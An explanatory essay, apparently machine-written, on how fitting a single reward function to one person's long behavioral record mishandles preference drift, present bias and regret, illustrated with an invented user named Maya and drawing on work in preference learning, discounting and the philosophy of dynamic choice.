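# Learning One Reward Function from a Person Who Changes: Drift, Present Bias and Regret in Long Records of Behavior

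## What goes wrong when one reward function is fitted to a person who changes?

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what to aim for from people's choices, ratings and other behavior. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal down. For example, people can recognize a helpful reply or a film worth an evening, but few could state the rule that makes it so. The result is a reward model, a function that assigns a number to an outcome (such as a video, a reply or a plan for the evening) so that the system can search for outcomes with high numbers.

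Recommenders and AI assistants now hold months or years of data on the same person. In that time, tastes shift, plans fall through, and people come to wish they had chosen differently. A "self" here means the person at one time, with the preferences they hold then. A longitudinal record, meaning one person's dated choices, ratings and conversations over such a period, comes from many selves whose preferences differ, but the standard methods fit one reward function to the whole record.

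### From choices to numbers

The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(a) for the reward a person gets from option a. The chance that they choose a over b is then

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

When two options have equal rewards, the model predicts that the person will choose each half the time. If one option's reward is higher by 1, the model predicts that the person will choose it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change them. To fit the model, a developer searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If someone picks a over b 73% of the time, the fitted reward for a is 1 higher than the reward for b, and the other 27% of their choices count as noise.

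Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT, has three steps, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error procedure, to push the language model toward replies that score well. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chatbot, and covers mostly style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same underlying formula but trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Inverse reinforcement learning needs no comparisons. It starts from a series of actions, such as a year of viewing, and looks for a reward function that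 would make those actions sensible, usually assuming that people mostly pick what rewards them more.

All of these normally assume one fixed set of preferences. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) note in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that RLHF and DPO often assume that all annotators have the same preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing techniques model a person with "a single, static reward function", which leaves it unclear whether a system should serve the person's past, present or future preferences.

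### Maya's year

In a year-long record, an invented user named Maya opens a video app on weekday evenings. On Sundays she plans the week with her assistant, and most of those plans include studying after work for an accounting certificate. In August she changes jobs. Four things in this record can look like Maya changing her mind.

Drift is a lasting change in what she prefers. For example, she watches crime series until August, then switches to documentaries in the autumn and keeps choosing them on both weeknights and weekends. A week of documentaries while she had a cold would not be drift. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark that draws on real engagement histories, similarly distinguishes enduring preferences from short-term intents, such as being interested in a city only until a trip there is over.

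Present bias is extra weight on whatever happens now. On Sunday Maya chooses study for Tuesday at eight. On Tuesday at eight she chooses video, and the following Sunday she chooses study again. Her taste has not drifted, since Sunday's choice keeps coming back. Tuesday's choice is a reversal: it departs from what she chose in advance for the same occasion. (One explanation lies in her discount function, the weight she gives a reward according to how far off it is.)

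Regret is a person's later judgment that they should have chosen differently. On Wednesday morning, Maya tells the assistant that she should have studied. She could also regret an evening of study that made her miss a friend's call, so regret is not limited to one kind of choice. Machine learning uses "regret" in a different sense, to mean a measure of lost reward.

New information changes what she believes. In September she learns that her new employer does not care about the certificate, and she stops planning to study. She may still want a secure career, as she did in spring, and have learned only that studying no longer leads to one. In the record this looks just like drift, because she chooses to study less often after August. Her preferences could also have drifted at the same time.

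What happened in August is enough on its own to cause problems for a fixed reward function. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), which tests assistants on simulated six-month histories, includes a similar case. A user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct frameworks, without saying so. Li and colleagues define the reward for a reply as a function of the user's current state, so a score based on the old state ranks replies by a reward the user no longer holds. All 25 models they tested picked the outdated answer more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. The best model answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 20%. The tendency to pick the outdated answer is more informative than the low score, because the benchmark kept only questions that five models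 missed without the history.

### Pooling the record

This example leaves August aside for now and assumes that Maya's preferences within each situation hold steady all year. The record contains 1,000 choices between video and study for a weekday evening. She makes 900 of them on the evening itself, three or four a night, and chooses video 70% of the time. She makes the other 100 on Sundays, about two each week, and chooses study 90% of the time.

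Maya therefore chooses video 630 times on evenings and 10 times on Sundays, or 640 times in 1,000. The Bradley-Terry formula turns 64% into a reward advantage of ln(640/360), about 0.58, for video. If the two situations are given equal weight instead, video's share is the average of 70% and 10%, or 40%, and study leads by 0.41, even though Maya's choices in each situation are the same. Study takes the lead once Sundays carry more than a third of the weight.

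| Weight on evenings / Sundays | Video's pooled share | Video's fitted advantage | Average of the two selves' own advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 (the record as it stands) | 64% | +0.58 | +0.54 |
| 70 / 30 | 52% | +0.08 | −0.07 |
| 50 / 50 | 40% | −0.41 | −0.67 |

(The last column comes from fitting each situation separately, which gives video an advantage of 0.85 on evenings and −2.20 on Sundays, and then averaging those two numbers.)

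A developer who fits one model to the whole record has adopted an aggregation rule, which turns the preferences of several selves into one ranking. Each self counts in proportion to the data it leaves. Evening Maya gets nine times the weight of Sunday Maya because the app is open on evenings, which is a poor reason to favor her. Weighting the selves equally or giving recent choices more weight would also need a defense. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise argues that pooling comparisons from many evaluators does not recover a neutral "human preference", only a score that depends on the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss function.

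A developer who checks only the pooled accuracy will not see the errors in the fit. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed that when its assumptions fail, a Bradley-Terry fit converges to the closest match the formula allows to the observed choice shares, with each pair weighted by how often it came up. Maya's record has only one pair, so the model matches its 64% share exactly. However, that prediction is 6 points off on evenings and 54 points off on Sundays.

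Optimization then widens the gap. In the standard setup, the trained system chooses an option with probability proportional to its original probability times exp(strength × reward), where strength sets how strongly training favors high-reward options. If the system originally recommended video and study equally often and the strength is 5, an advantage of 0.58 makes it recommend video about 95% of the time. Maya chose study in more than a third of the recorded cases, but the system now recommends it only about 5% of the time, and its influence may teach her to want it less.

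### Time as a hidden context

With more than two options, the rule implicit in the fit becomes stranger. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the central result. It defines hidden context as any information that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. The obvious example is the annotator's identity, but the paper also mentions preferences that depend on the day of the week or the month of the year when the model ignores the date. Maya's case fits this definition, with the time of choice as the hidden context.

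Their theorem assumes that pairs of options come up uniformly at random, that data are unlimited and that the reward function can take any shape. Under those conditions, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, a rule from voting. An option's Borda count here is its average win rate against the other options across all the hidden contexts.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that sorting options by fitted reward also sorts them by recorded win rate. The proof works for any distribution from which the compared options are drawn independently. At the best fit, no small change to an option's reward improves the fit, which is true only when the option's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its recorded one. The predicted win rate rises with reward along the same curve for every option, so options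 with higher rewards also have higher recorded win rates. The paper traces the core identity back to Zermelo, before Bradley and Terry.

Adding housework to Maya's options shows the effect. Say 60% of comparisons come from evenings, when she always ranks video first, study second and housework last. The other 40% come from Sundays, when she ranks study first, housework second and video last. Video beats both study and housework 60% of the time, for an average win rate of 60%. Study beats video only 40% of the time but always beats housework, so it averages 70%, and the fitted model ranks study first. If housework is removed, the model ranks video first again, even though Maya's preferences between video and study haven't changed. If the system instead shows housework less often, the ranking switches when housework falls below a fifth of the options drawn.

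Voting theorists have long known that Borda can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes. Video is such an option here. Many developers replace mixed answers on a pair with the majority answer before they fit the model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. Under Copeland, Maya would get video instead. Developers who clean labels this way probably don't intend to choose between a person's conflicting selves.

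Work since 2025 has mostly made the result more general and more worrying. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extended it to DPO, so the problem remains even without an explicit reward model. They also built an example with two equally common types of user and three responses, in which raising one response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% flips the order of the other two. Unlimited data would not prevent the flip, because it comes from the mix of options shown, which the company chooses in a recommender.

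One might want the average reward across contexts instead, so that strong preferences count for more than weak ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an aid program for low-income students; a minority needs that information badly. The average favors including it and the Borda count favors leaving it out. The middle row of Maya's table shows the same split in miniature: at 70/30 the pooled choices favor video, while the average of the two selves' advantages favors study, because Sunday Maya is more decided. (Whether a unit of reward on Sunday equals a unit on Tuesday is a separate problem.)

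Comparisons alone cannot recover the average in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for choices that follow the hidden preferences without noise, and Shirali and colleagues for any continuous model of noisy choice, as long as nobody records which type of user made which choice. But the fitted ranking does agree with the average if the hidden context only adds random noise that is independent for each option and drawn from the same distribution. Passing moods may roughly fit this condition, in which case pooling over them does little harm. Evenings do not fit it, because they make video more appealing and study less appealing at the same time.

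### What a dated record adds

The theorems assume that the options being compared are drawn at random. In a behavior log, the hour affects both which choices Maya faces and how she makes them. The app offers her videos at nine in the evening, and study plans come up on Sunday because she asks about them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe this as confounding. In their example, medical experts ask niche questions, receive replies full of jargon and also like jargon, so the data overstate how much other people would like it. To correct for this, a developer needs to know the context of each choice and see a range of options within each context. If textbooks come up only on Sundays, the log can't show how Maya would respond to one on a Tuesday, however long it gets.

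*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the best average utility that any system could give a mixed population with what RLHF gives it after fitting a reward model to a "mythical" representative user. If the compared options appear independently, the worst-case ratio of the first to the second can grow exponentially with how sharply people's choices track their utilities. If the options are correlated, as they are in most logs, the ratio has no upper limit. These worst cases do not describe a typical recommender, but they show that a pooled fit is not guaranteed to serve a person's different selves well on average.

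Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices reveal the average direction of preference but not the reason for a split, which could be one person wavering, several people firmly disagreeing, or people with no preference being forced to pick. Richer data, with repeated answers from the same annotator, can separate out the persistent part of the disagreement, because answers from one annotator disagree less often than answers from different annotators. The same comparison can be made for Maya, with kinds of situation in place of annotators. Two random choices from her year disagree 46% of the time, and two from the same kind of situation disagree about 40% of the time. The gap is modest, even though her selves could hardly be more opposed, because Sundays are so rare in the record.

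Response times are another source of information about preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from psychology in which a person weighs evidence until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences lead to quick decisions. Choices and response times together then recover the average preference, even with a single choice from each anonymous person. On data about choices between sooner and later rewards, adding response times removed the bias that remained in an estimate from choices alone. The method assumes that everyone shares the same threshold, but it seems doubtful that even one person's threshold stays the same across a year. At ten at night Maya may tap the first thumbnail because she is tired, and the method would count her speed as evidence of a strong preference.

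The simplest input to add is the time, which a personal record already contains. Recommenders that learn by trying items and observing the response usually assume that a user's liking for an item does not depend on when it appears. The model in *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) lets that liking vary with the hour and the day of the week. It is uncertain how much of a person's behavior such inputs could explain. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, estimate that 72–74% of the variance in the psychological profiles people express lies within the same person. That figure deserves caution because it rests on three Reddit posts per user, covers personality and values more than preferences between options, and counts measurement error as variation within the person. Their two ways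 of scoring the posts had an average correlation of only 0.06 for the same trait.

If Maya's model took the hour as an input, it would have two rewards, predict the 70% and 10% correctly, and no longer misdescribe her. But that still wouldn't determine what a system should do on Tuesday at eight, because her choices on Sunday and Tuesday are about the same evening. A system using the reward for that hour would play the video, while one following her Sunday plan would open the textbook. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) treats such a person as a series of selves with conflicting interests, whose preferences somebody has to combine much like those of different people.

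## Why do people reverse their own plans?

If Maya gives more weight to whatever is happening now, her Sunday and Tuesday selves will disagree about what to do on Tuesday evening, even if they agree about how enjoyable a video is and how much the certificate is worth. Economists have studied this possibility since Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who makes the best plan they can will follow it if they learn nothing new and everything turns out as they expected. He concluded that they generally won't. A person has dynamic consistency if the plan they ranked best in advance is still the one they rank best when the time comes.

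### Why only exponential discounting keeps plans stable

A person might give one date more weight than another for two reasons, and only one of them can lead the person to reverse a plan. Strotz's example is drinking champagne next September 26. Someone may value that day because it is their birthday, which is equally true in March and in September. Or they may value it more the closer it is, so the weight they give it changes as time passes.

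A person gives weight d(n) to a reward n days away, with d(0) = 1. On Sunday, Maya compares the effort of studying on Tuesday, two days off, with a benefit that arrives on Wednesday, three days off. The ratio d(3)/d(2) is how much a unit of benefit on Wednesday counts against a unit of effort on Tuesday. By Tuesday evening, that ratio has become d(1)/d(0). If the two ratios differ, she will accept some plans on one day and reject them on the other. Reversals are therefore ruled out only if d(n+1)/d(n) is the same number, γ (gamma), at every distance. Then d(1) = γ, d(2) = γ², and d(n) = γⁿ, which is exponential discounting. Exponential discounting also prevents reversals, because each passing day multiplies every remaining weight by 1/γ and leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. Strotz called this "the harmony case".

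The table compares exponential discounting with its two main rivals.

| Discount function | Weight n days ahead | 1 day | 10 days | 11 days | Tomorrow relative to today | Day 11 relative to day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | γⁿ | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1/(1 + kn) | 0.50 | 0.091 | 0.083 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Beta-delta, β = 0.7, δ = 1 | βδⁿ (today counts 1) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

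A hyperbolic discounter hates waiting from today until tomorrow but hardly minds a one-day wait that starts in ten days. The beta-delta model, also called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, is a simpler version of this idea. Delta is an ordinary exponential discount factor, and beta, when it is below 1, further reduces the value of everything that isn't immediate. Dean (2022) explains in the lecture slides *Time Preferences* that economists mostly use beta-delta because the hyperbolic function is hard to work with. In the beta-delta model, a person's ranking of two rewards can flip only when one of them becomes immediate.

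Impatience is different from inconsistency. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.5 cares very little about next month and may never plan to study, but they won't plan on Sunday to study and then drop the plan on Tuesday.

Dean describes an experiment in which thirsty people chose between juice now and twice as much in five minutes, and 60% took the juice now. When both options were delayed by another 20 minutes, only 30% took the earlier juice. Hyperbolic discounting can produce this shift. If k is 1.5 per five minutes and twice the juice is twice as good, juice now is worth 1 and the double portion 0.8. With the added delay, the earlier juice is worth 0.14 and the double portion 0.24. Passing changes in taste could also make people switch, but as Dean points out, those should be random, and here the choices shift in one direction.

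### A study session and a gym membership

Suppose Maya loses 6 units on the day of a study session, mostly from giving up a video, and gains 8 the day after. Her beta is 0.7 and her delta is 1. A day or more ahead, both the loss and the gain lie in the future, so the session is worth 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4 and she plans it. On the day, only the gain is discounted, so the session is worth 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4 and she watches a video. The following Sunday, next Tuesday's session is worth 1.4 again. This reproduces the cycle in her record without changing the 6 or the 8.

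The model also predicts which plans Maya will abandon. With a beta of 0.7, when the day comes she will do a task that takes 6 units of effort only if its benefit is at least 6/0.7, or about 8.6. She will plan tasks with benefits between 6 and 8.6 and then abandon them, but she will carry out tasks with larger benefits.

The second example comes from *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025). A person can buy a gym membership or go home. If they buy it, they can exercise or go home, and if they exercise, they enjoy the benefits. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0. The discount function is 1/(1+t), where t counts steps, so the first three steps have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

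From the start, buying the membership and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Going straight home is worth 0, and buying the membership without using it is worth −1, so the best plan is to buy and exercise. Once the person has bought the membership, though, exercise is immediate and the benefits are one step away, so exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, while going home is still worth 0.

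What the person does next depends on how they handle the conflict, and Skalse and Abate define three types of agent:

| Agent | Rule | Behavior | Value as seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Make the best plan from here and take its first step, ignoring whether the rest will happen | Buys, then goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Predict one's own later choices and pick the best action given them | Goes home without buying | 0 |
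| Resolute | Keep to the ranking one had at the start | Buys and exercises | 1 |

All three agents have the same reward function and the same discount function. With exponential discounting they would also behave identically, as Skalse and Abate prove, so a developer who assumes it never has to choose between them. Without it, the sophisticated agent's record looks like that of someone who has no interest in fitness. (How far behavior can reveal a person's discounting is a question for a later section.)

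Strotz had already described the sophisticated strategy, which he called consistent planning. A person using it rejects any plan they won't follow and chooses the best of the rest. The alternative was precommitment, which means removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it. A resolute agent needs neither, but it does need memory. Skalse and Abate show that in some tasks it has to act differently in the same situation depending on how long ago it started, whereas naive and sophisticated agents can always decide from their current situation alone.

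Reversals can also be partial. Dean's slides include a person dividing a cake over three days. Suppose the cake has 24 slices and the person has a beta of 0.7, a delta of 1 and logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of a day's portion adds the same amount of value. On the first day, the best plan is to eat 10 slices, then 7, then 7. A naive eater has 10, but on the second day favors the present again and eats 8.2 instead of the planned 7, leaving 5.8 for the third. In a log of behavior, this would look like a mild change of mind.

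### What happens when the date arrives

The juice experiment shows that people are less impatient when choosing between distant rewards than between near ones, but it doesn't test whether people make plans and then break them. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) tested this by asking the same people to choose again once the distant date had arrived.

The participants were first-year students in economics tutorials at the University of British Columbia. They chose between $100 at one date and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later. They also made a set of choices with a tenth of the money, which gave similar results. Each student's answers give three numbers. The first is the smallest amount they would accept next week in place of $100 today. The second, given on the same day, is the smallest amount they would accept in week 5 in place of $100 in week 4. Halevy's assistants collected the third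 four weeks later, when they asked for the smallest amount the student would accept in a week in place of $100 on the spot.

Halevy uses these numbers to separate three properties that are easy to confuse:

- **Stationarity:** on any one day, only the amounts and the gap between the dates matter, and not how far off the dates are. The two answers from week 0 match.
- **Time invariance:** the person treats "now or in a week" the same way whatever the calendar date. The two answers about immediate money, from week 0 and week 4, match.
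- **Time consistency:** the person ranks the same two dated payments the same way in advance and on the day. The two answers about weeks 4 and 5 match.

If any two of these properties hold, all three numbers are equal, so the third property holds too. Researchers who use a questionnaire given on a single day to infer that people reverse their plans are measuring stationarity and assuming time invariance.

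Halevy ran a main experiment, with 117 students in the analysis, and a second version with 59. In the main experiment, a coin toss decided whether the earlier or the later choice would count. A student might have matched the two choices to hedge against the coin, so in the second version only the later choices counted, and students didn't know in advance that they would choose again.

| Pattern in the $100 choices | Time consistent? | Main experiment | Second version |
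|---|---|---|---|
| All three properties hold | Yes | 35% | 37% |
| Only time consistency holds | Yes | 13% | 5% |
| Only time invariance holds | No | 10% | 10% |
| Only stationarity holds | No | 21% | 20% |
| None holds | No | 21% | 27% |

Just under half of the students were time consistent, or 56–60% if answers a dollar apart count as equal. The third row includes the textbook case of present bias, a person who is always more impatient about immediate money, whatever the date. Only 3 of the 117 students in the main experiment and 5 of the 59 in the second version fit that description. Many more, 25 and 12 respectively, had stationary preferences but still changed their answers when the date came. A researcher who used only a questionnaire from the first day would have classified these students as consistent, and would have classified the students in the second row as inconsistent even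 though they later kept to their choices.

Of the 61 inconsistent students in the main experiment, 37 became less patient when the money was available immediately and 24 became more patient, a split that chance could explain. Many of the 37 may have been short of cash. Twenty-five students took the immediate $100 every time in at least one of the two "now or in a week" lists, and 18 of the 37 were among them. Being short of cash in week 4 is a change of circumstances, or new information, and isn't evidence of present bias.

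Halevy attributes the second row to risk. Money now is certain, while a promise may fail, so a student who doesn't yet trust the experimenter will want extra to wait from today but not to wait from week 4 to week 5. If the experimenter is still paying in week 4, the student has no reason to change the earlier answer. Dean describes another explanation, from Gabaix and Laibson, in which people don't discount future rewards but see distant ones less clearly. When the signal is blurry, a sensible person moves their estimate toward the typical value. If that value is zero and the variance of the blur grows in proportion to the delay, the estimate is the signal multiplied by 1/(1 + kt), the hyperbolic function.

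Halevy's result is strong evidence against inferring broken plans from choices made on one day. It is weaker evidence about evenings like Maya's, because the students chose between sums of money a week apart, and people don't have to spend money on the day they get it. Other experiments have found more bias. Cheung, Tymula and Wang found that people allocated 7% more money and 4.2% more food to the sooner date when they decided on that day than in advance. They suggest that some careful studies found no present bias for money because the participants had higher incomes and fewer problems with self-control.

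In *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, the same three economists, Cheung, Tymula and Wang, later pooled the literature and estimated beta at 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for non-monetary rewards (0.643 to 0.857). They found stronger present bias for effort than for money, and stronger still for rewards such as real consumption. The money estimate corrects for selective reporting; in an earlier draft it was 0.87. In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019) examined 220 estimates from experiments in which people split a budget between two dates. They also found present bias on average. The type of reward was the main source of differences between studies, although correcting for selective reporting weakened that effect.

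These differences matter a great deal for a plan like Maya's. At a beta of 0.938, she would abandon a task with an effort of 6 only if its reward were less than 6.40, so she would go ahead with the study session, which has a reward of 8. At 0.750, the session has a net value of exactly zero on the day. An estimate from financial choices would make her look much more reliable about studying than she is.

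The period people treat as "now" also seems to be very short. In Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela's *How Soon is Now?*, 494 people in Kenya divided money between dates. Beta was between 0.902 and 0.924 when the researchers sent the same-day payment to people's phones right after the session. Present bias disappeared when they paid at the close of the business day instead. A log that records only the date of each choice could therefore miss present bias entirely.

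Researchers still disagree about whether people are less consistent about effort than about money. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger reported that people were inconsistent about effort and consistent about money. Halevy objects that their participants made the advance decisions about effort in a laboratory and the later ones online, so the setting changed as well as the time. The objection to that experiment is fair, but it doesn't explain the gap between money and consumption in the pooled estimates.

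### Temptation without a change of self

So far, a reversal has meant that Sunday's self and Tuesday's self rank the same two evenings differently. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) offer an account in which the two selves agree. In the morning, the person in their example prefers a vegetarian lunch, but at noon they crave a hamburger. This person might pick a vegetarian restaurant to avoid the hamburger. Gul and Pesendorfer conclude that people have preferences over menus as well as meals, and that a tempting item can make a menu worse even if nobody orders it.

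They give each option x two numbers. One, u(x), is its value when nothing else is available, and the other, v(x), is how tempting it is. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

The person chooses the option with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the v of the most tempting option minus the v of the chosen one.

In Maya's case, let studying have u = 8 and v = 0, and let video have u = 3 and v = 4. An evening with only the textbook is worth 8, and an evening with only video is worth 3 + 4 − 4 = 3. If both are available, she studies because studying has the higher u + v (8 against 7), but resisting the video reduces the evening's value by 4, to 4. If the pull of video (v) rises to 6, its u + v is 9 against 8 for studying, so she watches, and the evening is worth 9 − 6 = 3, the same as with only video.

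In both cases she would rather not have the app on her phone, and she would say so on Tuesday as well as on Sunday. Since the app is there, watching really is her best option in the second case, because resisting would cost too much. Strotz would say that her Tuesday self is glad to have the app. This matters for anyone who wants to help her. If Gul and Pesendorfer are right, removing the app makes her better off from every point of view, and if Strotz is right, one self gains at another's expense. (Whose ranking should count in that case is the subject of a later section.)

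We couldn't tell from Maya's choices which explanation is right, even if her record covered decades. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) showed that for any finite set of choices that fits Strotz's theory, some self-control preferences fit equally well.

The main objection to the temptation account concerns an axiom called set betweenness. It requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the two menus combined are no better than A and no worse than B. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue that this rules out plausible kinds of temptation. Suppose that Maya can resist a video, and can resist a game, but finds it exhausting to resist both in one evening. The combined menu, with both temptations, is then worse for her than a menu with only one. The axiom forbids this, because the formula includes only the effort of resisting the most tempting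 option. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge such cases and exclude them to stay close to the standard theory. That exclusion seems hard to defend for a video feed, which shows people one tempting item after another.

### Does reason require people to keep to their plans?

Strotz thought it was rational for people to drop a plan that they no longer rank best. A person's discount function today differs from yesterday's because it is "the old one shifted forward in time", so their ranking of plans can change. If we treat the reversal as a mistake, we may wrongly discard either the plan or the choice that broke it.

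People who reason this way can end up with something that none of their selves wants. *Guard against temptation* (Gold, 2021) describes a person who would like one biscuit with their coffee. Before and after teatime, they prefer one biscuit to none, and none to two. Once they have eaten one, they prefer two to one, and one to none. A sophisticated agent foresees eating the second biscuit and so doesn't take the first. Yet every self, including the self that wants two, prefers one biscuit to none.

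The philosopher Edward McClennen, who developed the idea of resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), took cases like this as a reason to carry out the plan. He argued that a person who can stick to a plan does better by their own standards than one who always expects to abandon theirs, and doesn't have to give anything up for a precommitment. The argument works well for the biscuit because everyone gains. It works less well for a single Tuesday of Maya's, since studying leaves her Tuesday self with −0.4 instead of 0.

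The case for resolve is stronger when the choice repeats. With one session tonight and another next week, tonight's self values studying both times at −0.4 + 1.4 = 1.0 and never studying at 0. So even at eight o'clock on Tuesday, Maya would rather study every week than never. But she would most like to watch a video tonight and study next week, which is worth 1.4. Next week's self will reason the same way, and if each self acts on that reasoning, Maya never studies. Gold (2013), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control*, treats giving up smoking as the same kind of problem, a prisoner's dilemma played by one person's successive selves. Each self does better by defecting whatever the others do, but when they all defect, they all do worse than if they had cooperated.

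Each self normally asks what "I-now" should do. Gold's solution is for each self to ask instead what the person over time should do, and then play its part, as a member of a team would. Gold calls this intrapersonal team reasoning. It involves more than caring about one's later selves. If Maya needs a minimum number of study evenings to pass her exam, a Tuesday self who cares equally about all the others but expects them to skip has no reason to study, because one evening won't be enough. A self who reasons as part of the team looks for the best combination of evenings and does her share. The plan Maya made on Sunday helps because it saves her from working this out again, and because remembering it may prompt her to think of herself as the person over time.

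Gold acknowledges that although this solution shows resisting temptation can be rational for a self who identifies with the whole person, giving in can be equally rational for a self who doesn't. Reasoning about means and ends can't decide between them, because the two selves have different ends. Gold objects to McClennen on similar grounds. If the argument for resolve is that it brings more benefit overall, why add up the benefit over one person's life, rather than over a single evening or all of humanity?

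Gold sketches two other possible answers. Christine Korsgaard argues that people have projects that take years, and that pursuing them requires a person to regard their later self as the same agent. This argument might apply too widely, since some projects belong to groups, and the same reasoning could then require a person to put the group first. Michael Bratman argues that planners have reason to value governing their own lives over time, and that the regret they expect to feel can help them stick to a resolution. He does not claim that reason requires everyone to have this aim.

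Brian Hedden, in *Reasons without Persons* (2015), denies that rationality requires people to stick to their plans. On Hedden's view, rationality applies only to a time-slice, meaning a person at a single moment. What a person ought to believe or do now depends on their present state of mind, and their past plans have no special authority over them. One of Hedden's arguments comes from puzzles about personal identity. If a machine made two copies of a person, philosophers would disagree about which of them, if either, was the original, but it would be odd if they had to settle that dispute before anyone could say what the copies should rationally do. Hedden compares sequences of choices that leave every time-slice worse off to a prisoner's dilemma between two people. The outcome is bad, but no single agent could choose the whole sequence, so none of them chose irrationally.

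The dispute is about whether a person over time is an agent with their own ends or just a name for a series of selves. Gold's account seems closer to how people think, since few of us experience an exam as a negotiation with strangers. But Gold concedes that a choice isn't a mistake merely because it departs from an earlier plan, and this point matters most for interpreting a record like Maya's. To call Tuesday's video a mistake, we need a further reason, for example that Maya believed as she pressed play that she had better reason to study. Her Sunday plan can still matter on Hedden's view. If she was better rested on Sunday and had thought about the certificate for longer, her Tuesday self should take the plan seriously for the same reason she would listen to a well-informed friend.

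## How much do preferences change over months and years?

Maya can switch between planning to study and watching videos every week without her tastes changing, but her move from crime series to documentaries is a change in taste. The more often people make such changes, the sooner their old choices stop being a good guide to what they want. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed, partly because ratings and logs can change for reasons unrelated to taste.

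### Ratings before and after an event

The human panel that Li and colleagues released with HorizonBench comes closest to measuring what an assistant would need. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys about two weeks apart. Each time, they rated 52 everyday preferences, such as their liking for spicy food or competitive environments, on a seven-point scale. They also named something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, picked six preferences it might affect, and rated those. In the next survey, they said whether they had done it and rated the six again. The full dataset has 83,024 ratings.

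Li and colleagues count an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events with complete ratings that had happened or were under way, 17.5% met this standard (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The ratings that moved changed by 3.64 points on average, a little more than the distance between "strongly dislike" and neutral. The share of events that count depends heavily on the threshold. It is 69.6% if a move of one point is enough, 45.7% at two points and 6.6% at four.

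A more serious problem is that the paper gives no figure for people who had no event. Some ratings would move three points in two weeks anyway, because people misread a question, answer in a bad mood or click carelessly. If each rating had a 13% chance of moving that far, independently of the others, about 17.5% of events would meet the standard without any change in taste. A 13% chance is probably too high for noise to be the whole explanation, but the true effect of events is likely to be smaller than 17.5%. The dataset could supply a comparison, since participants also rated preferences tied to events that they then cancelled or postponed, but Li and colleagues left those events out of the estimate.

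The panel is also unusual, since about 87% of participants worked in data annotation or AI training and all but one were under 40. Participants chose the six preferences they expected the event to affect, so other preferences probably changed less. Two weeks is too short to distinguish drift from a passing reaction, such as enthusiasm for exercise after a first race.

### What a log can show

Logs contain far more data than surveys and don't depend on people's descriptions of themselves. *PersonaMem-v3* draws on more than a million social media events from Meta, including likes, saves and skips. It classifies 1,554 trajectories, each following one user's engagement with one category of content. In 77%, the user kept coming back to the category. Interest faded in 13%, grew in 8%, and spiked briefly in 1%.

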